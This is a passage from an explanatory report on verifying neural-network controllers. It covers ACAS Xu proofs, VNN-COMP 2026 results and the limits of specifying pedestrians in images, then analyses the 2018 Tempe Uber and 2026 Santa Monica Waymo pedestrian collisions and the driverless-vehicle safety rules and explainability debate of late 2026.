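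These inputs are named quantities with units, so the researchers could write requirements as ranges. One requirement covers an aircraft approaching from 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of straight ahead, with minimum speeds set for both aircraft. The network must not choose "clear of conflict" anywhere in those ranges. The table gives five of the ten requirements.

| Requirement | Networks | Result | Total time |
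|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower aircraft: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | Proved for 41, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Aircraft approaching from straight ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 7.8 hours |
| Nearby aircraft approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
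| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The counterexample in the last row revealed a real fault. The network disagreed with the original table, as it also had in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain it. Another requirement was that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst option when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Of 36 networks, 35 violated this requirement, but the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous instruction. The fault was in the requirement, which shows that a proof's usefulness depends on how well people write the requirement.

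### Why verification can take so long

Standard methods can quickly check a requirement for any one on-off pattern of the ReLUs, but 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues avoided checking most of them by repeatedly tightening the bounds and splitting a ReLU into its two cases only after simpler adjustments had failed several times. After splits on about 10 percent of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined whether each of the others was on or off. The 41 proofs in the first row of the table took 1.5 million splits in total.

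No method is likely to be fast on every network, because the problem is NP-complete. Katz and colleagues proved this by turning a well-known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "q₁ or q₂ or q₃". With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can represent that condition:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

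The value of y is 0 if all three values are 0, and 1 if any of them is 1. A network that adds up the y values for n conditions can output n only if some choice of values satisfies them all. A quick way to check whether the network can ever output n would therefore be a quick way to solve 3-SAT. Unless P = NP, no method can perform this check for every network in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size.

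This is a worst case, and in practice proof time depends heavily on the width of the input range. For one ACAS Xu input, Katz and colleagues proved in six seconds that changing each number by up to 0.01 would not change the advice. For changes of up to 0.1, the proof took four hours.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

Newer tools use the same two ideas on graphics processors. They calculate bounds that track the inputs, split a case when its bounds are too loose, and repeat. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how 13 such tools performed in July 2026. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

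Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within a limit of 116 seconds each, including the one about strong turns that had defeated Reluplex. Larger networks gave mixed results:

| Network | Weights | Allowed change to the image | Results of α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 1/255 of the brightness range in every pixel | 123 of 200 proved |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 in every pixel value | None of 45 proved, 36 counterexamples |
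| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | From a single pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 proved |

VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition, yet it was easier to verify than transformers with less than a thousandth as many weights. Transformers use attention, which is harder to bound than a ReLU, and so do many driving models. Driving models can also be much larger than VGG-16. Alpamayo 1.5 has 10.5 billion parameters, about 76 times as many.

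Attempts on larger transformers have so far relaxed the standard of proof. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checked whether tiny input changes could alter the next word that GPT-2 (124 million parameters) predicts. The method multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor chosen by experiment. Raising the factor from 1.5 to 2 eliminated the wrong certificates that sampling had exposed, but lowered the share of cases certified from 54 to 40 percent. The higher factor's success in every sample so far is good evidence that the remaining certificates are correct, but not proof.

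Verifiers also have bugs. Even α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect answer in the main track, and another tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A third tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, far more than the winner. This may be a real advance, but the designers of these problems had removed most of those with known counterexamples, and they warn that the rest may not expose an unsound tool. Ladner and colleagues want to require proofs that a separate program can check. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the network runs on rounded numbers.

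### From a proof to a car that stops

The ACAS Xu proofs concern which instruction the network gives, not whether an aircraft that follows it will avoid a collision. For a simple braking controller, basic physics can show that the car will avoid one. Suppose a network receives only the car's speed and the distance to a stationary obstacle, and a verifier proves that it always demands braking of at least 3 m/s² when the obstacle is within 30 metres and the speed is at most 11 m/s. A car that comes within 30 metres of the obstacle at 11 m/s then needs at most 11²/(2 × 3) = 20.2 metres to stop, so it cannot hit the obstacle. This assumes that the brakes deliver what the network demands and that the measured distance is correct.

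Existing tools can analyze controllers of this kind. CORA, one of the competition's entrants, can check whether a car controlled by a network keeps a safe distance over a period of time. On 50 problems about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN proved the specified property in 34 and found counterexamples in the other 16.

A camera makes the task much harder. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) studied a simulated emergency-braking system that used one. They did not expect to be able to prove such a system safe, so they tried to falsify it by searching for a collision. The car approached a stationary car at up to 40 mph from up to 60 metres away. Within 30 metres, the system used radar, which they assumed measured distance exactly. Beyond 30 metres, it relied on a camera and a neural network that classified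 each picture as containing a car or not.

The search had three steps:

1. Assume that the network is always right, and find the starting speeds and distances from which the car avoids a collision.
2. Assume that the network is always wrong, and do the same.
3. Take the starting points that are safe in step 1 but not in step 2, and look there for pictures that the real network gets wrong.

In the third step, the researchers described each picture with three numbers: the other car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They defined by hand how these numbers corresponded to pictures of one car on a desert road. The classifier AlexNet missed the car in dim pictures that showed it in the middle of the road. Given such a picture, the simulated car crashed when it started at 25 mph (40 km/h) and 40 metres from the other car, and when it started at 27 mph and 45 metres away. When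 the researchers moved the other car to one side in the second case, AlexNet detected it and the simulated car did not crash.

This paired test isolates the camera's part in the crash, but the camera may not fully explain it. A car travelling at 40 km/h when the radar takes over at 30 metres needs to brake at only 2.1 m/s² to stop in time. If the car had not sped up by then, the braking controller must have acted too late or too weakly. Another classifier missed a car less than 5 metres away, but this made no difference because the radar controlled the braking at that distance.

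Dreossi and colleagues suggest that the same division of the problem could support a proof if a verifier covered every picture in the uncertain region. Even then, the proof would apply only to one car on one road, described by three numbers. There are 256 to the power of 1.8 million possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, and almost all of them lie outside that description.

### What counts as a pedestrian in pixels?

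The proof for the one-unit car began with p = 1, but a real network receives pixels, and nobody has a formula that picks out the images in which a pedestrian is ahead. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues, for language models, that proving a claim about every input in a set is feasible only if a rule can describe the set. A range of speeds such as 5 to 20 m/s meets that condition, unlike the set of images with a pedestrian ahead.

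Most image benchmarks start from a photograph that a person has labelled and allow every pixel to change by a limited amount. If that amount is small, the proof covers only near-copies of the photograph, so a proof for a pedestrian in a black coat would not cover the same person in a white one. A large amount lets in images without a pedestrian. Suppose a dark coat has a brightness of 40 and the road behind it 100. Allowing each pixel to change by 30 permits an image in which both are 70, where the coat has vanished and braking is no longer clearly right.

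Ranges based on camera movement are more meaningful but have been tiny. One benchmark in the competition, MetaRoom, moves a camera in a mapped room by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 15 m/s covers in less than a millionth of a second.

An image generator, a network that draws a picture from a few numbers, offers a better way to describe the inputs. The verifier treats the generator and the network under test as one long network. In the competition's cGAN benchmark, the generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture. The estimate must stay close to the requested distance for every combination of the five inputs in a small range. Of 21 such problems, α,β-CROWN proved 8 and found counterexamples to 12. In a similar benchmark with a network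 that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images, it solved all 60 problems, 59 of them with proofs.

The same method could in principle work for braking. A generator would draw a pedestrian from numbers for distance, position and clothing, and a planner would replace the distance estimator. But the proof would cover only pictures that the generator can draw. If it never draws a crouching child, the planner could fail to brake for crouching children and still pass. A counterexample might also arise because the generator drew a pedestrian badly or left one out, rather than because the planner was at fault. The cGAN pictures are at most 64 by 64 pixels, far smaller than a planner's usual input. Comparing a generator's pictures with real ones, as NeuroNCAP did with its renderer, can test the generator but can't prove that it is accurate.

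Named concepts could also replace the missing definition. For a planner like CW-Net, an engineer might try to prove that whenever the score for "close to cyclist" is above 0.9, the planner chooses a trajectory that slows down. Concept scores are a short list of numbers, so the range is easy to specify. But in CW-Net's track test, the score stayed below 0.01 with a cyclist in front of the car, so even a correct proof about scores above 0.9 would not have applied to that scene.

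A separate pedestrian detector could be used to identify the images that contain a pedestrian, with the requirement that the planner brakes for every image in which the detector finds one. Engineers could write this in the competition's new requirement format, which allows more than one network in a requirement. However, the proof would not cover pedestrians the detector misses, and the planner would have to brake for any meaningless pattern the detector classifies as a person.

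### A proof without a reason

For the one-unit car, the proof and the reason are almost the same, because both rest on the pedestrian input cancelling the bias. A proof for a larger network is a list of cases, each with a pattern of active and inactive ReLUs and some bounds. Nobody could turn the 1.5 million splits behind one ACAS Xu requirement into a reason that a pilot or an investigator could follow. Katz and colleagues turned to automatic verification because they thought people could not reason through large networks by hand.

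A proof can also succeed for networks that brake for different reasons. Take the two cars from the section on imitation learning:

car 1: brake = 0.6p + 0.4b

car 2: brake = 0.4p + 0.6b

Let b be 1 if the brake light is on. With a pedestrian ahead and b anywhere from 0 to 1, car 1 brakes at 0.6 or more and car 2 at 0.4 or more. A verifier would prove that both cars always brake at 0.4 or more for a pedestrian, although car 2 relies more on the brake light. A third car that braked at 1 all the time would also meet this condition.

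More specific requirements can separate these cars. Requiring that a car not brake when p and b are both 0 rules out the third. To measure how much each car relies on the brake light, a verifier can run two copies of the network with the same pedestrian but different values of b, and bound the difference between their outputs. The bound is 0.4 for car 1 and 0.6 for car 2. These bounds hold for every scene in the range, whereas removing an object from a single scene measures the dependence only in that scene. Katz and colleagues describe a similar two-copy check that bounds how much the outputs can change when the inputs change slightly, but they could complete it only on small networks.

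## Two investigated pedestrian collisions and what regulators ask for

A proof covers a range of inputs specified beforehand, whereas collision investigators work backwards from the single scene in which the car failed. In a fatal collision in 2018, they could trace most of the decision because the driving system consisted of modules with named outputs.

### Tempe, second by second

On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo SUV with an experimental Uber driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the events, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the system worked.

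Lidar (which measures distances with laser light), radar and cameras detected objects, and software assigned each object to one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". The system then predicted the object's path from the usual goal of its class, such as driving along the lane, and from its earlier positions, called its tracking history. Three design rules affected what happened:

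1. When an object's class changed, the system ignored its tracking history.
2. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so the system treated them as stationary.
3. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either. The system could predict that they would cross from their measured speed, but only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path | Deceleration needed to stop (m/s²) |
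|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | 1.8 |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | 2.0 |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the left lane | 2.5 |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and other in turn | Left lane and stationary in turn | 3 to 4 |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the left lane | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | 6.8 |
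| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 8.4 |

Every column except the last comes from the log. The last is v²/2d, where v is the car's speed and d is its distance from the point of impact.

When the radar first detected the woman, gentle braking would have been enough to avoid hitting her. But each time the system changed her classification, it treated her as a new object with no tracking history. If a classification lasted long enough for some history to build up, the system predicted that she would move along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle there normally would. Otherwise it predicted that she would stay where she was. A person walking at 1.5 m/s crosses a lane of that road in less than three seconds.

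The system planned, 1.5 seconds before impact, to steer to the right of the woman, whom it had classified as a stationary object. She was walking to the right, so 0.3 seconds later that plan no longer worked. The system then classified the situation as an emergency, which Uber defined as one that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk (the rate at which braking builds up) above 5 m/s³. It suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

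After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the system sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually. The operator had been looking down towards the phone on which she was streaming a television show. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

Besides the one-second delay, the car's jerk limit of 5 m/s³ also mattered. Under that limit, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up from zero to 7 m/s², and only 1.2 seconds remained. The car was already slowing slightly for a planned turn. If it had braked at once within both the jerk and deceleration limits, it would still have hit her at about 31 mph. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the speed would have been about 22 mph. By this estimate, the delay and the jerk limit contributed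 about equally to the force of the impact.

### Where the explanation came from

Investigators did not need to read a network's weights to establish any of this. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber gave them a summary of the relevant events and, at their request, a playback of the sensor and vehicle data. The investigators compiled the timeline from the sensor systems' output. The NTSB's reports also describe the design rules that linked an object's class to its predicted path and the predicted path to braking. The group that examined the automation consisted of an NTSB investigator, a senior Uber manager and a Volvo adviser.

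Volvo's control modules had also stored between 8 and 15 seconds of data, and the NTSB found that their record of the car's motion was consistent with Uber's. But Volvo's data could not confirm the class labels, because only Uber's system had recorded them.

The NTSB established that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian, but not what in the sensor data made it choose "vehicle" or "bicycle". In one passage, the NTSB attributes the error to the absence of a crosswalk. By the system's described design, however, a crosswalk affected the goal assigned to a pedestrian after classification, so its absence does not explain the wrong class. In another passage, the NTSB says only that identifying objects is difficult for any automated driving system. The bicycle may have caused the misclassification, which investigators could have tested by presenting the same woman without it.

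They did have several reconstructions of the crash, each of which changed something about the car:

- Uber simulated it with software from September 2018. The new version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before it, and avoided her.
- Volvo simulated its factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.
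- Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicles, used a real car of the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The factory system avoided the dummy or slowed the car considerably.

The track test is the most convincing evidence that a different system could have prevented or softened the impact, because it used real sensors and an outside organisation ran it. Uber's simulation is less useful for finding the cause because Uber had made several changes between the two versions. The newer one combined sensor data differently, kept the tracking history, included crossing anywhere as a possible goal for pedestrians, and had no braking delay. To find out which changes mattered, Uber would have had to rerun the simulation with one change at a time.

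The NTSB determined that the "probable cause" was the operator's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Its operators said they encountered people crossing away from crosswalks, and their training prepared them for it. Uber therefore knew this happened but had not designed the system to expect it.

### Santa Monica

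On January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) draws on video from the car and a school surveillance camera. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car, coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but hit her near its right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

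The NTSB account confirms the speed before braking but gives no impact speed. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the impact speed below 6 mph and says that, according to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. It does not name the publication or give the reaction time that the model assumed.

Basic physics shows how much depends on that reaction time. If a car brakes equally hard throughout,

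impact speed² = approach speed² − 2 × deceleration × braking distance

In mph, the last term is 17² − 6² = 253 for the Waymo car and 17² − 14² = 93 for the modelled human. The modelled human therefore brakes over 37 percent of the car's braking distance, or 1.2 metres instead of 3.2 at a deceleration of 8 m/s². A car at 17 mph covers the difference in about a quarter of a second, so Waymo's claim implies that its car began braking that much earlier. This is plausible, but confirming it would require Waymo's logs and the details of its model.

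The comparison also assumes that the human approached at 17 mph. A car approaching at 15 mph would have stopped in time if it had braked at the same point and as hard as the Waymo car, because 15² is only 225. At 10 mph, even the slower-reacting human would have hit the girl at less than 3 mph, because 10² − 93 is only 7. Whether 17 mph was too fast for the street that morning therefore matters at least as much as how quickly the car reacted.

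The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an investigation five days after the collision with its *ODI Resume* (2026). The agency is examining whether the car exercised "appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, including the system's intended behaviour around schools, its adherence to speed limits and its response after the impact. According to the NTSB, the limit at the collision site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before it. The NTSB does not say how fast the car was moving inside the slower zone.

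Neither agency appears to have published a conclusion by late 2026. Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries over hundreds of millions of miles is good evidence about its cars in general, but it can't establish whether this car approached the school too fast.

### What outsiders could check

| Part of the decision | Tempe | Santa Monica |
|---|---|---|
| Speed before braking | Uber's log, consistent with Volvo's modules | 17 mph, confirmed by the NTSB |
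| Speed at impact | 39 mph, in the NTSB's report | Below 6 mph, from Waymo |
| Moment of detection | 5.6 seconds before impact, from Uber's data | "Immediately", from Waymo |
| How the system classified her | Every change of class published | Not published |
| Rules that led to the braking | Described in the NTSB's reports | Not published |
| Comparison with another driver or system | Simulations by Uber and Volvo, independent track test | Waymo's model of a human |

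Investigators may already have more information about the Santa Monica collision than the NTSB has released, and Waymo is a party to the investigation, as companies often are. But readers of the public record can check only how the car moved, not why. In both cases, the evidence about how the system went from sensor data to braking came from the company that built it.

### If an end-to-end model had been driving

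If an end-to-end model had driven the car in Tempe, the log might have contained camera images, the car's motion and the planned trajectories, but no sequence of object classes and no design rule about crosswalks. Some end-to-end models output boxes around pedestrians, but the planner doesn't have to use them, as with PARA-Drive. Investigators would have to experiment on the model, and whether they could do so would depend on what the car and the company had saved.

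They would first need the sensor data exactly as the network received it. Compressing video may change the numbers that enter the network, even if the video looks the same to a person. Thirty seconds of video from ten cameras, at ten images a second and 1,000 by 600 pixels, takes up 5.4 gigabytes uncompressed, so a car could store the last half-minute before a crash.

Investigators would also need the exact version of the weights and the surrounding software. For a model like Alpamayo, which starts each trajectory from random numbers, they would need those numbers too. They should first run a replay without changing anything. If it does not reproduce the logged trajectory, they are not studying the decision that led to the crash.

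In the replays that follow, investigators would edit the scene. The car in Tempe did not brake for the woman, so removing her would probably change nothing, and they would have to look for edits that make the car brake. They could remove the bicycle, paint a crosswalk under her feet, or do both, while keeping the car's recorded speed and position. If the model braked only when the crosswalk was added, it would have a flaw close to that of Uber's software, which had no rule for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The model might have learned this behavior because most pedestrians in its training data crossed at crosswalks.

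Such a result would come from a few edited images, whereas in Uber's car the rule was part of the design. The investigators would have to repeat the edits with other people, roads and distances before they could confidently describe the model's rule. They would also have to account for any safety layers around the planner, since a backup can stop a car when the planner would have kept it moving, as in CW-Net's cyclist test.

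A full replay is even harder because the recorded images no longer match the simulated car's position once it brakes and no longer follows the recorded path. A renderer then has to draw new images, which NeuroNCAP's renderer could not do for pedestrians.

With access to the weights, investigators could also look for internal features that respond to pedestrians. These could help them tell whether the network failed to detect the woman or detected her and drove on anyway, as UniAD and VAD did with stationary cars. But in the planner that Gagvani and colleagues studied, the features that responded to an added pedestrian were only weak evidence of why it braked. Such a feature would therefore justify running another replay, but it wouldn't be enough to support a finding in an accident report.

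Once the cause was known, Uber could change the rule that discarded tracking history. An end-to-end model would be harder to repair because it would probably need retraining. Retraining can alter the model's behaviour in other scenes, so its developer would have to test the whole model again.

### What approval rules require in late 2026

International rules now call for manufacturers to argue that their systems are safe. On June 24, 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two parallel texts, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The first is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. The second also suits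 countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

Both rely on a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* lists the main duties in the draft:

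- an audited system for managing safety within the company
- evidence that simulations, track tests and road tests are credible
- a safety case made up of claims, arguments and evidence
- reports of serious incidents once the vehicles are in use
- a device in each vehicle that records safety-relevant data about the driving system

Japan's representative said the rules rely more on these duties than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

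To claim in a safety case that its car "avoids pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks at speeds up to 45 mph", Uber would have needed test evidence and an argument that the tests covered enough situations. An auditor who compared the claim with the design would have found that the system assigned no goal to such pedestrians. Uber had no formal safety plan at the time, so it had no document in which it had to make and defend such a claim.

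For an end-to-end model, the auditor could still examine the tests but would find no design rule to compare them with. None of the listed duties requires a manufacturer to explain how a learned component reached a particular decision. If a manufacturer included heat maps, features or concept scores as evidence, the auditor would have to judge whether they were faithful. The draft did contain a statement on the use of artificial intelligence, which the industry associations CLEPA and OICA addressed in a clarification paper, *ADS* (2025). UL 4600, a standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, and ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles, cover related topics.

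The recording requirement may matter most to investigators, but its value depends on what the device stores. A log of object classes and warnings would have explained much of the Tempe crash. The same kind of log from an end-to-end car might show only that the model was driving and did not request braking. GlobalAutoRegs notes that the drafters were still amending the data-recording specifications in the final version.

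The United States took part in drafting the global rules but has not simply adopted them as domestic law. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft and on how it might relate to future US action. AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle administrators, preferred performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones. NHTSA's 2017 guidance included data recording among twelve safety topics, but the guidance was voluntary. After the Tempe collision, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit safety assessments, which NHTSA would then evaluate.

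US companies have to report certain crashes, and Waymo's report prompted NHTSA's investigation of the Santa Monica collision. In 2026, NHTSA sought to renew this reporting for three years, with fewer requirements and more focus on safety-critical information. A crash report can alert the agency to something it should investigate, but it doesn't preserve the weights or images needed for a replay.

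China published its own mandatory standard in July 2026, which according to GlobalAutoRegs takes effect for new vehicle types in July 2027. China's representative had told the UN working party that the national rules would follow the global draft but add more detail. At least two more rounds of amendments to the UN texts are planned, with final proposals due by January 2029.

### Should regulators require explanations?

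The Tempe collision is a good argument for requiring explanations. Investigators could identify the discarded tracking history and the missing goal, so Uber could correct both, and others could check their own systems for the same faults. If Uber had known only that the car failed to brake for one woman with a bicycle, it might have added more pictures of people with bicycles to its training data and left the rule about crosswalks in place. Explanations also help with situations that the tests in a safety case leave out.

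But the Tempe crash is also an argument against relying on them. Uber's system already followed explainable rules, but this did not protect the woman, because the company kept testing it on public roads without a rule for people who cross away from crosswalks. A duty to explain would have helped only if someone had also been required to check the explanation and act on it.

A more serious problem for learned planners is that regulators would struggle to distinguish faithful explanations from merely plausible ones. If the law required an explanation for every stop, companies could meet the requirement with sentences like Alpamayo 1.5's, which read well but are often unreliable. The requirement might also push companies towards designs that are easier to describe but drive worse, although CW-Net's results suggest that the loss in driving performance can be small. Rules based on performance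 avoid both problems because a car that stops for pedestrians passes regardless of its internal design.

A narrower requirement would serve investigators better for now. Regulators could require companies to keep the exact inputs, weights, software and random numbers from every serious collision, and to let an independent body run the model on altered scenes. These tests would not depend on any method of interpretation, and outsiders could use them to check companies' explanations. Companies would object to exposing trade secrets and recordings of people in the street, so the independent body could run the tests on the company's premises without taking a copy of the model. It could not safely leave the choice of replays to the company. Uber chose to rerun the Tempe crash with its improved software, which showed that the new version would have stopped the car but not which of the old faults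 had mattered most.
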